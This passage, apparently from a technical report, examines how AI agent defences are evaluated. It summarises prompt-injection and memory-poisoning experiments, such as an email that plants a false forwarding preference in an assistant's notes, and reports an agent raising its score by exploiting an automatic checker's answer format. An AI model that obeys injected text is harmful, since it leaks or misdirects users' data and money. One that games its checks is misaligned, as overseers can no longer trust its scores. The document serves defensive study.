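Dwork and colleagues turn this into a method called Thresholdout. The analyst can examine one set of data freely but can reach a second set, the holdout, only through a program. The program compares each new version of the screen's miss rates on the two sets. If the rates are close, the analyst gets only a confirmation. If they differ too much, the version has overfitted the first set, and the program returns the holdout miss rate with random noise added. The number of versions the analyst can check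 may grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that overfit is at most about the square of that size.

Thresholdout would probably not make a test set of 300 messages safe to reuse. Its noise has to hide the influence of individual messages, and miss rates of 1% and 2% differ by only three messages. The guarantee also assumes that the holdout and the future messages are independent draws from the same unchanging source, so it protects the operator against the engineer's own tuning but not against attackers or changing mail.

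Property D has this problem built in, because the layer tests every proposed change to the assistant's notes on the same 200 tasks. Suppose a change would break 1% of all the tasks the assistant might face. The chance that none of the 200 is among them is

$$0.99^{200} \approx 13\%$$

If the assistant keeps rewriting a rejected note, and each version breaks a different 1% of tasks, the chance that at least one of five versions is accepted is about even. If one is accepted, the assistant gets worse at its job, even though the layer has followed its rule each time and D still holds as worded. Regularly replacing some of the 200 tasks would help.

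It is less clear how much ordinary reuse distorts results. Public benchmarks have held up well, and a familiar explanation, according to *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), is that developers respond mainly to clear improvements over the previous best. The paper proves that this protection weakens when a benchmark returns scores on several criteria, because the test set must then grow much faster with the number of submissions. Controlled attacks on four language-model benchmarks demonstrate the weakness, but the paper leaves open how often it occurs in normal development. Tests of governance layers usually return several scores, such as misses, false alarms and delay.

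Tuning prompts raises the same issue. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that when developers use benchmark examples to search for a better prompt, those examples also determine which prompt they report. The operator's simplest remedy is to set aside some malicious messages, leave them unopened until the screen is final, and test the screen on them only once.

### From the theorems to a message screen

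The operator can't derive a miss rate for its screen from any of these results. They concern estimating a quantity or predicting a label under exact assumptions, and a screen built on a neural network is not a linear sketch. The positive results are just as limited. A robust count of requests stays accurate under attack, but blocking accounts based on that count may still fail to stop the attacker.

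The mistake bounds assume that some rule in the class is always right and that the learner receives the correct answer after each message, but the operator may never discover that a malicious email got through. A finite bound can also be too large to be useful. A screen with a billion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each can represent at most 2 to the power of 16 billion rules, so its Littlestone dimension is at most 16 billion, while an attacker needs only one mistake. How many emails it takes to find one depends on the particular screen, and researchers have begun to measure this by attacking real AI defences.

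## Fixed and adaptive attackers: what experiments measured

Experiments can directly test the premise that nobody chooses inputs to defeat the system by keeping the defence the same and changing only the attacker. A fixed attacker sends text written before the test, usually the same text for every defence, while an adaptive attacker revises its text after each response. If a defence does about as well against both, its result on a frozen stream doesn't depend much on this premise.

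Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison in *The Attacker Moves Second* on twelve published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the defences target prompt injection, and others target jailbreaks, in which the attacker is the user, trying to get harmful material out of the model. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the paper appeared at USENIX Security in 2026.

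The twelve defenses work in four ways. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add markers or instructions to the model's prompt. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors, like the office assistant's message screen. Data Sentinel and MELON run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

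Each automated attack repeatedly proposes texts, scores what the defended system did with them, and uses the best ones to propose more. One version is a search in which a language model suggests the revisions, with up to 800 queries per task. Another uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to improve the attacking model itself, with 32 sessions of five tries for each case. The search attacker saw the system's outputs and, against detectors, the detector's confidence score. The reinforcement-learning attacker also had the methods section of each defence's paper.

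The table gives the search's results on AgentDojo, the simulated workplaces described earlier. A task counts as lost to the fixed attack if one standard text works, and to the adaptive attack if any text works within the 800 queries.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
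| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The other five defences did no better. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, while the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and they got past StruQ and Data Sentinel in every case tested.

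The row without a defence is easy to skip but matters a great deal. A defence's contribution is the reduction it makes compared with no defence under the same attack:

$$\text{protection} = 1 - \frac{\text{success rate with the defence}}{\text{success rate without it}}$$

For PIGuard with Gemini 2.5 Pro, protection is 100% against the fixed attack and 29% against the adaptive one. For GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack can't measure protection, because it never succeeded even without a defence. A detector tested on that model with those texts would have received a perfect score even if it detected nothing.

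In the table, Spotlighting cut the success rate of adaptive attacks on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. They also report that the search varies a lot from run to run, so part of that drop may be due to chance. PIGuard's remaining protection looks more consistent, but Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it.

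On tasks where the search succeeded, the median number of queries to the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. Leaving out the tasks where it never succeeded understates the typical effort, but these medians are still far below the 600 or so random emails needed to beat a screen that misses 1 in 200.

### More tries or better tries

An adaptive attacker gets more tries than a fixed one, and its later tries can be better. Comparing one fixed text with a search of up to 800 queries measures the combined effect of these two advantages.

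*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested AI attackers against defending models in 21 scenarios, with up to 15 rounds per contest. The attacker saw the earlier responses and could change its approach, while the defender remembered nothing from previous rounds. Attackers succeeded in 0–1% of contests when only the first round was counted, and in 8.3–19.0% over 15 rounds, depending on the defending model.

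That looks like strong evidence of learning, but repetition could explain much of it. If each round had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 rounds would be

$$1 - 0.99^{15} \approx 14\%$$

and with a 0.5% chance per round it would be about 7%. Separating the two explanations would take a control group of attackers who make 15 tries without seeing any responses. For an operator the distinction may not matter much, since a real attacker can do both. It does matter for deciding what a frozen test should contain, because a tester can add more attempts to a fixed stream but can't add responses to the system's behaviour.

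The attack on Data Sentinel provides better evidence of learning. The reinforcement-learning attacker began with texts that the defence immediately refused, and its scores were uniformly low. Partway through, it found a few texts that partly worked and then improved rapidly, a pattern that repetition without learning wouldn't produce.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a like-for-like comparison, because the fixed and adaptive attacks each plant one text per case. The adaptive attacker writes six texts for each goal, one after another, and keeps the best. The reported rate is the share of cases in which that text works, across the different requests users might make. The attacker has no access to the model or the defence, doesn't know which defence is running or what the user will ask, and learns only how many times each text succeeded.

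The next table shows their results for GPT-4o-mini agents over 389 cases. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| Reminder | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
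| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

PIGuard is the clearest case of a good result on frozen inputs that did not hold against adaptive attacks. Against the fixed text, it would have satisfied the office assistant's property B, a miss rate under 1%. But it must have missed at least 28% of the adaptive cases, because an attack succeeds only if it gets past the screen and the agent then acts on it.

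Ma and colleagues also varied the number of texts the attacker could write against PIGuard. The success rate was 26.0% with two texts, 28.0% with six and 30.8% with twelve, so two texts were enough to produce most of the increase over the fixed benchmark's zero. This suggests that the zero owed much to how narrow the benchmark's one standard text was, and that a frozen stream with more varied attacks would have exposed some of the weakness. However, before writing its first text, the attacker had already seen how several existing attacks scored against the same defence.

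### Where adapting gained little

In several rows of the table, the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the fixed one. With no defence, the adaptive attack succeeded in 52.4% of cases and the fixed attack in 58.6%. The gap was wider on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the rates were 34.7% and 50.4%.

The explanation is mostly a rule of the test. Ma and colleagues start each search from existing attacks, including the fixed text, but require the attacker to submit something new. They wanted to measure what adaptation adds, and an attacker free to resubmit the fixed text could never have scored below it. A real attacker faces no such rule. The rate he can reach for each goal is at least

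$$\max(\text{fixed}, \text{adaptive})$$

so the undefended agent's true exposure is at least 58.6%. The shortfall appears mainly where the defence was already weak. A blunt instruction works well on an agent that nothing protects, and the subtler texts that get past filters are less persuasive.

Four defences held up for a more interesting reason. Progent, DRIFT, ROPE and CaMeL restrict what the agent may do instead of trying to recognise malicious text, and all four stayed below 9% on GPT-4o-mini under both attacks. The highest adaptive rate for any of them on any of the five models was 9.0%, for DRIFT with Gemini 2.5 Flash. CaMeL and ROPE check where the values in an action came from, which rewording doesn't change. (How far such designs amount to a proof is a separate matter.)

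Each of these results has a drawback or a caveat. With CaMeL, the agent completed only 26.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 66.7% without it. Progent reduced task completion only slightly on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn, a second and more open-ended benchmark, it cut completion from 46.7% to 6.7%. ROPE kept most of the agent's usefulness on both benchmarks, but some of the same researchers developed both ROPE and AutoDojo, so an attack by another team would be more convincing. For Progent and DRIFT, the attacker practised against a version with a cheaper helper model than the one in the final test, so Ma and colleagues treat those figures as lower bounds.

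A low attack success rate sometimes comes from the model rather than the defence. Against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, the fixed attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases and the adaptive one in 1.8%. But 1.8% is not a safe upper limit, since the search by Nasr and colleagues raised the success rate against a different small model, GPT-5 Mini, from 0% to 75%, using up to 800 queries per task. Ma and colleagues ran each combination once, report no margins of error, and advise against drawing conclusions from small differences, so most gaps of a few points in the table should probably count as ties.

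### When the order of defences changes

A frozen test might overstate how well every defence works and still identify the best one. The driving studies gave some support for this, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the overall open-loop and closed-loop scores. For the ten defences in the table above, the rank correlation between the fixed and adaptive rates works out at about 0.83. Most of the disagreement comes from PIGuard, which falls from joint first under fixed attacks to sixth under adaptive attacks.

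Another team found much less agreement. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven existing defences and their own, called RETA, on two small models. Each fixed rate averages five kinds of fixed attack over 420 cases, and each adaptive rate averages six kinds of adaptive attack over 40 cases. These are the results for one of the models, Qwen3-4B:

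| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% |

Here the rank correlation across the eight defences is about 0.41, and for the second model, Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.29. PIGuard did much better than Prompt Sandwiching on the fixed results, so an operator relying on them would choose PIGuard. Under adaptive attack, PIGuard did no better than having no defence, while Prompt Sandwiching still halved the attack success rate. The same two defences swap ranks on the Llama model.

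The two columns cover different cases. Adaptive attacks are expensive, so He and colleagues ran them on 40 cases chosen because the undefended model was already vulnerable there. This makes the absolute rates hard to compare across columns, but it doesn't explain the swap, because every defence faced the same 40 cases. A lack of variety in the frozen set doesn't explain it either, since PIGuard scored 3.3% against five kinds of fixed attack and still failed against attackers who could respond to it.

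Prompt Sandwiching is not a safe choice either. When Nasr and colleagues tested it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacks succeeded on 95% of tasks. They used a stronger attacker and different models, so even an adaptive test ranks defences only for the attackers it includes. Averaging over six attacks also makes every defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker would use whichever worked best. Counting only the most successful attack on each defence, the mean success rate on Qwen3-4B was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones.

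Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, compared two closely related training methods, BCT and ACT, and found that their ranking on GPT-OSS-20B reversed when the attacker was trained against each version of the model. Both methods teach a model to treat a tampered prompt like the original. BCT trains the model's written output to match, and ACT trains its internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). One set of fixed attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against BCT and 29.6% against ACT. An attacker trained specifically against each version succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against ACT.

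That comparison is loose because the fixed figures come from classification tasks and the adaptive ones from general instructions, so the change of task may have contributed to the difference. Under adaptive attack, ACT did better than BCT on four of the five models, but BCT did better on Phi-4-reasoning, and neither method worked well on Gemma-4-E4B-it. Against jailbreaks, ACT lost very little of its protection when the attacker adapted, and the adaptive attacker's success rate fell to near zero on three of the five models.

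### Defences that learn from attacks

An obvious response is to train the defence on adaptive attacks. In a simple first version of this, He and colleagues added texts from an automated attacker to a model's training examples. The success rate of a separate adaptive search fell from 57.5% to 40.0%, but for one kind of fixed attack left out of the training, it rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The automated attacker had found two formulas that worked and kept producing variations on them, so the model learned mainly those two.

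RETA changes the training by rewarding the attacker for finding new strategies as well as for succeeding, and by teaching the model to check each planned action against the user's request. The request is a better reference than the suspicious text because the attacker can't rewrite it. After this training, the same adaptive search succeeded in 7.5% of cases, and the model completed 60.8% of ordinary tasks, down from 61.9%.

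This is the best result among the defences that leave the agent free to act, and it is more credible because He and colleagues trained and tested on different sets of tasks. Still, 7.5% is three of 40 cases, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 20%. The team that built the defence also ran the attacks. Ma and colleagues cite a 2020 study that broke thirteen image-recognition defences whose original evaluations had already included adaptive attacks. A defender's own adaptive test is much better than a fixed one, but in both cases one team writes the rules and the test, which is a weakness.

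### People against running agents

People may be better attackers than automated methods. Nasr and colleagues also held an open contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. In each challenge, a participant attacked an agent in one of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. The agent was live, in that a real model read the participant's text and chose its actions in response, but the mail and travel bookings were invented. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but they didn't know which model they faced or whether a defence was in place.

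Participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. Nasr and colleagues report that participants beat every challenge, but the paper's tables show a success rate of 0.0% for a few pairings of model and defence, which may be due to rounding.

The share of submissions that succeeded was often very low. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its thinking mode, MELON cut it from 11.1% to 0.4%. Even at 0.4% per attempt, about 750 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, and a contest with hundreds of entrants can easily supply that many. The per-attempt figures are also erratic. With PromptGuard protecting Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. A detector is unlikely to help attackers that much. The gap may instead reflect differences in skill between challenges, or entrants who kept submitting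 after they had won because the contest paid extra for the shortest successful text.

People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%, but this compares the combined results of many people with a single run of the search. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two scored below the search. Human attackers as a group are therefore still a harder test than this automated search, but a typical participant probably isn't.

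### Whether the attackers had it too easy

Much of this evidence comes from attackers with privileges that a stranger emailing the office assistant wouldn't have. These privileges vary enough across the experiments to show how much they matter.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker good information but few tries. It tests agents that use websites through screenshots or page code, on local copies of ten real sites. The attacker knows how the defence works but can't see inside its model, and has ten rounds to revise each page. An attack succeeds only if the agent completes the attacker's final action before the defence raises an alarm. The average success rate was about 92%, both for the 10 set-ups with agents that see only screenshots and for the 11 with agents that also read page code.

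| Attacker | Knows about the defence | Learns from each try | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, search | In some tests, its full design | Outputs and, for detectors, a confidence score | 800 queries per task |
| Nasr and colleagues, contest | Not whether one exists | The agent's reasoning and tool calls | Repeated submissions |
| Zhang and colleagues | How it works | The responses of the defence or the agent | 10 rounds per page |
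| Ma and colleagues | Only the general types in use | The number of successes | 6 texts per goal |

Attackers do better when they know the defence, but they can succeed without knowing it, so hiding a screen's design is sensible but won't make a weak one secure. The search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 76% of tasks against MELON with Llama-3.3-70B when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and in 95% when it had the full description. More feedback can also lower an attacker's success rate. When Ma and colleagues told their attacker why each text had failed and gave it PIGuard's internal scores, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attacker concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote texts that the agent was less likely to follow.

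The 800-query search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, so the rest of its query budget added little. These attackers can, however, fail without consequences. In AutoDojo, each text may be tried on up to 21 user requests, so six texts can mean more than a hundred runs of the agent. A real governance layer could block a sender after five suspicious messages, which would make the search slower and riskier.

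Limiting and logging repeated attempts wouldn't stop an attacker who practises elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues found that pages developed against one agent also worked on others without changes. An attacker who buys the same or similar screening software can make all the failed attempts privately and send the operator only the finished message. The operator should still limit and log repeated attempts, but shouldn't count on seeing any.

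### What an average leaves out

Most of the rates above are averages over scenarios, but an attacker can concentrate on the scenario where the defending model does worst. In the benchmark of Jain and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall record, losing 8.3% of contests, while GPT-5.4 lost 11.1%. But on one scenario Opus lost 60% of contests (95% interval 36% to 80%), while GPT-5.4 lost 7%. The published transcripts work out to 15 contests per scenario for each defending model, so this scenario accounts for about a third of Opus's losses.

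The ranking of the three defending models varied widely between scenarios, scoring 0.21 on a standard measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one found alone, so a test with a single attacker, however persistent, will miss some attacks that a second would find.

AutoDojo shows the same unevenness by type of work. PIGuard's 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini includes 56.3% in the simulated bank and 8.6% in the travel agency. The attack's success also depends on how much the user leaves to the agent. When the request specified the action and every detail, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases. When the request named the action but left details such as the payee to a document, it succeeded in 31.1%. When the user told the agent to do whatever a document listed, it succeeded in 54.2%, but that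 figure comes from only 24 cases built from four tasks.

Published defences also differ from what companies run, which is usually several layers together, and there is less evidence on this point. The search still succeeded in 90% of tasks against Model Armor, a commercial Google product, with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got through when they combined several detectors. Stacking detectors may add less protection than it seems to, because an attack that gets past one will often get past the next.

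Another kind of added layer, such as the payment gate, doesn't read the text at all. If a malicious email gets the office assistant to propose a £5,000 payment, the gate still checks for a matching approval and doesn't find one. The success rates above don't apply to the gate, but they do apply to the £700 invoice, which never reaches it. "Pay this week's invoices" is a request of the middle kind, in which the user names the action and the documents supply the payee and the amount. The operator could make it safer by having the assistant take bank details only from records that incoming mail can't change.

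## Inputs and agents that change over time

Attackers change their texts on purpose, sometimes within minutes. The last premise of the transfer argument also rules out slower changes, which may be unplanned. For the office assistant, these changes can affect the inputs, the correct decisions or the agent itself.

The inputs drift when suppliers start sending links to a billing website instead of attaching invoices, or when fraudsters switch from crude fake invoices to replies from stolen accounts. The correct decisions drift when the firm lowers its approval limit from £1,000 to £500. A £700 payment that needed no approval in May needs one in June, although the email and the proposal look the same. The agent drifts when the assistant writes in its notes that a supplier's invoices never need checking, and months later pays a false one.

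The share of wrong decisions at time t depends on all three:

$$e_t = \sum_x P_t(x)\,\Pr[f_t(x) \neq y_t(x)]$$

P_t(x) is the share of live cases that look like x, y_t(x) is the correct decision on such a case, and f_t(x) is what the governed system does with it. A test before launch estimates e_0. If the operator repeats the frozen test in June, the stream still has the old cases and answers, and only f is up to date. The repeat can show that the system has become worse at its original job, but not that the mail or the approval limit has changed. Under the new limit, it would even count a correct hold on the £700 payment as an error. The operator's own stream is even less useful, because its scripted proposals stay the same however the assistant changes.

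### Testing on later data

In malware detection, test results can depend heavily on the dates of the training and test data. Researchers commonly collected several years of apps, shuffled them, trained a detector on one part and tested it on the rest. Shuffling lets a detector learn from apps newer than those it is tested on, which is impossible in real use. In *TESSERACT* (2019), Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues trained Android malware detectors only on older apps and tested them on newer ones, and detectors with excellent published scores did much worse.

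The same thing could happen to the message screen. Attacks tend to come in campaigns of similar messages, and a shuffled split puts messages from each campaign on both sides. Suppose the screen misses 1% of attacks from campaigns it has learned from and 20% of attacks from new ones. A shuffled test would give a miss rate of about 1%. If 40% of December's attacks belong to campaigns that began in December, a screen built on mail up to November would miss

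$$0.6 \times 1\% + 0.4 \times 20\% = 8.6\%$$

of them. Once it has a year of recorded mail, the operator could build a screen on January to September and test it on October, November and December separately. The three results would give a rough idea of how fast the screen goes out of date and how often it needs an update. They would still leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

PIGuard's failures against newly written texts give some idea of what new attacks can do to a real prompt screen. But the experiments varied the attacker instead of the date, so we can't estimate a monthly rate of decay from them.

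Newer mail doesn't help when the correct decisions have changed. Someone who knows the current rules has to review the old answers. This is easy for the new approval limit, since only payments between £500 and £1,000 need a new answer. A change in what the firm considers confidential could affect thousands of events, and two managers might disagree about the right answers.

### Prohibitions in long sessions

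The position paper *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) distinguishes systems by where they accumulate experience: in the text of the current session, in an external store such as the assistant's notes, or in the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Experience in the session text can change an agent in an afternoon, with no update to the model.

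Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested whether models keep following their instructions as a session gets longer. Each of 4,416 trials put one of 12 models through a scripted session of debugging a web application. On the second turn, the model read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the model had to write a long incident report, and a program checked it against all eight rules.

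The table shows how often three of the models complied, with about 30 trials behind each figure.

| Turn | Mistral Large 3: no bullet points | Mistral Large 3: no code blocks | Mistral Large 3: incident number | Qwen 3.5: no bullet points | Gemma 4: no bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| 10 | 53% | 93% | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| 16 | 33% | 77% | 100% | 27% | 100% |
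| 25 | 20% | 53% | 100% | 10% | 100% |

Mistral Large 3's compliance with two prohibitions fell steadily and by a large amount, while every response still included the required incident number. An operator who checked only for that number would not have noticed the decline.

But the pattern is less general than the paper's title suggests. Mistral still followed its other three prohibitions at least 87% of the time. Qwen also neglected a requirement, ending only 23% to 47% of its responses with the audit marker. A fourth model, Nemotron, followed both kinds of rule inconsistently. For the remaining eight models, Gamage recorded only whether a response broke any rule. The share of Llama 3.3 70B's responses that did so rose from 3% at turn 5 to 47% at turn 25. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every response, at every conversation length.

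One explanation is that when the model follows a requirement, its responses contain examples it can copy later, whereas obeying a ban on bullet points leaves nothing to copy. Breaking the ban does leave an example, so one lapse may lead to more. Gamage favours another explanation, that the policy gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the text grows longer, but the experiment can't fully distinguish between the two.

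The amount of text predicted failures much better than the number of turns. In a second condition, Gamage gave the models descriptions of twenty extra cloud-computing tools, which added about 10,000 tokens. Compliance with the bullet-point rule at turn 5 fell from 73% to 50% for Mistral and from 60% to 10% for Qwen. Anyone who can register new tools with an agent might therefore make it less likely to follow its prohibitions, without writing any malicious instructions.

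Gamage recommends restating the prohibitions before a model reaches its "safe turn depth", the point where compliance falls to 50%. For Mistral this is about 10.6 turns, with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 16.7. Restating the rules takes little effort and is probably sensible, but 50% is a very late threshold for a security rule. The safe turn depth also depends on the set-up. Qwen's is 7.1 turns, but with the extra tools its compliance had already fallen to 10% by turn 5.

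All eight rules were about formatting. Gamage chose them because a program can check them reliably, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether "never reveal a password" decays at the same rate. Models also receive a lot of training against some harmful disclosures, which might make those prohibitions decay more slowly. Even so, the operator shouldn't rely on a line in the prompt about confidential records to ensure property C. The payment gate doesn't have this problem because its code works the same way however long the session has run.

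### One poisoned result in later sessions

Starting a new session clears the accumulated text but not the assistant's notes. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measures what a single malicious text can do through those notes. In its example, an email falsely claims that the user wants all outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, while an agent with memory might store the claim as a preference and apply it for months.

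Their benchmark links AgentDojo's tasks into sequences of sessions. In the first session, they append an attacker's text to one tool result, and the attacker does nothing after that. At the end of each session, the memory system stores the information it selects as useful, and before the next session it retrieves whatever seems relevant. The researchers compared five memory systems on 93 sequences, each within a single area of work, such as banking. They also had an AI optimiser rewrite the attacker's texts, using a description of the memory system and feedback from practice runs.

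The table shows the share of runs in which a GPT-5.6-Luna agent carried out the attacker's aim.

| Memory system | Plain text, first session | Plain text, any later session | Optimised text, first session | Optimised text, any later session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 25.3% | 45.7% | 19.4% | 71.0% |
| Memora | 23.1% | 38.7% | 24.7% | 66.7% |
| Letta | 24.2% | 16.7% | 25.8% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 14.5% | 9.7% | 39.8% |
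| Graphiti | 23.1% | 24.7% | 4.3% | 30.1% |

A test that stopped at the end of the first session would have measured a 4.3% attack success rate for Graphiti with the optimised text, and missed the 30.1% of runs in which the attack succeeded later. Part of the difference is due to repetition, because a sequence could have dozens of later sessions and a single success in any of them counted. The optimised text succeeded in 9.3% of later tasks with Graphiti and 46.3% with Letta.

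The malicious text also spreads. When an agent acts on it, the memory system may record that action as a new entry, which makes the instruction look like established practice. With A-MEM and the optimised text, about 63% of retrievals containing malicious content included entries written or altered after the first session. Deleting the original note would not have removed those entries.

The tests above began with an empty memory, which made the attack look stronger than it might be against an assistant with a long history. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations and mixed different kinds of work, the attack succeeded in at most 5.3% of later tasks. Letta had been one of the most affected systems, but the attack never succeeded against it in this test, probably because its existing contents left little room for the attacker's text. Against Memora,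 the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs. An operator who chose a memory system based on empty-memory tests could easily choose the wrong one.

In the runs with that history, the agents did their ordinary tasks about as well as before. This weakens the case for property D, because a gate that checks only whether the assistant still performs well on 200 tasks would probably accept the poisoned note.

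### Update gates and accumulated loss

Property D describes an update gate, which tests each proposed change before accepting it. Such a gate can also keep the previous version, so the operator can roll back.

Each decision can be reasonable while the total loss becomes serious. Suppose the gate tolerates a 1% relative loss per update because test scores vary by about that much anyway. After 20 accepted updates, the assistant may retain only

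$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

of its original performance, a loss of 18%.

D as worded tolerates no loss on the 200 tasks, but losses can still accumulate on other tasks. As calculated earlier, a change that breaks 1% of all possible tasks has about a 13% chance of breaking none of the 200. If the assistant proposes 150 such changes over a year, each affecting a different 1%, about 20 will pass, and the total loss will again be around 18%.

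The operator could compare every proposed version with the launch version instead of the previous one. A 1% tolerance would then limit the total measured loss to 1%, however many updates there are. But a loss that small is hard to measure. If the assistant completes 90% of tasks, chance alone moves its score on 200 tasks by about two percentage points. To detect a fall from 90% to 89% with 80% probability and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the operator would need about 12,000 tasks for each version. Running both versions on the same tasks would reduce that number, but 200 would still be far too few.

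*HarnessX* (Chen, Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of accumulated loss. The system repeatedly edits an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control software around the model. In each round, a second model studies records of the agent's work and proposes edits. A critic, also a language model, ranks them, but fixed checks determine which edit is accepted. One check rejects any edit that makes the agent fail a task it previously solved. This is stricter than a 1% tolerance, although the checks retest the tasks that prompted the edits and use no held-out set.

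In simulated customer service for a telecoms company, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent initially scored 89.5%. The system then added a reminder to the agent's instructions in each of five consecutive rounds. The score rose to 100%, then fell to 94.7% as later reminders conflicted with earlier ones. The critic flagged that all five edits were of the same type, but approved a sixth because the earlier ones had a good record. The score then dropped to 80.7%. It recovered two rounds later, after the system replaced the reminders with a different kind of edit.

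The gate allowed this because it gave the agent two attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if either succeeded. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability s. The agent then passes with probability

$$1 - (1-s)^2$$

If s falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the chance of passing falls only from 99% to 91%, so the gate will usually not detect the drop. The chance of passing falls to 75% when s reaches 0.5, and to 51% when s reaches 0.3. The gate becomes more likely to detect each equal drop as the damage accumulates, but by then several bad edits are already in place. Recording how often each task succeeds over many attempts would reveal the damage sooner, but would cost more to run.

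The telecoms agent recovered, but an agent using GPT-5.4 did not recover on GAIA, a set of varied research questions. It started at 73.8%, never improved on that, and ended at 49.5% after 15 rounds. The team then let the system keep several versions of the harness, send each task to the version with the best record on similar tasks, and test each edit only on the tasks assigned to that version. The final score was 87.4%, with no late decline. All the scores in *HarnessX* come from the tasks that guided the edits, so they don't establish how well either approach would do on new tasks.

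Scores can also rise for the wrong reason. In another GAIA run, one edit raised accuracy from 74.8% to 79.6%, partly because the agent exploited regularities in the answer format that the automatic checker expected. This became clear a round later from the records of the agent's steps. The score alone would have justified keeping the edit unchanged.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, points out that evidence of a change's usefulness is not permission to use it more widely, a weakness that better scoring can't fix. For example, a note that a supplier "can be trusted" might be accurate about delivery dates and help with dozens of routine emails, then lead the assistant to accept that supplier's new bank details without a check, even though nothing in the note is false or malicious. The survey also finds little evidence on repairing what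 an agent has derived from a bad update. A rollback would have to make those repairs if the update had spread as it did in MemoryDojo.

### Testing histories, learning from reports, or freezing

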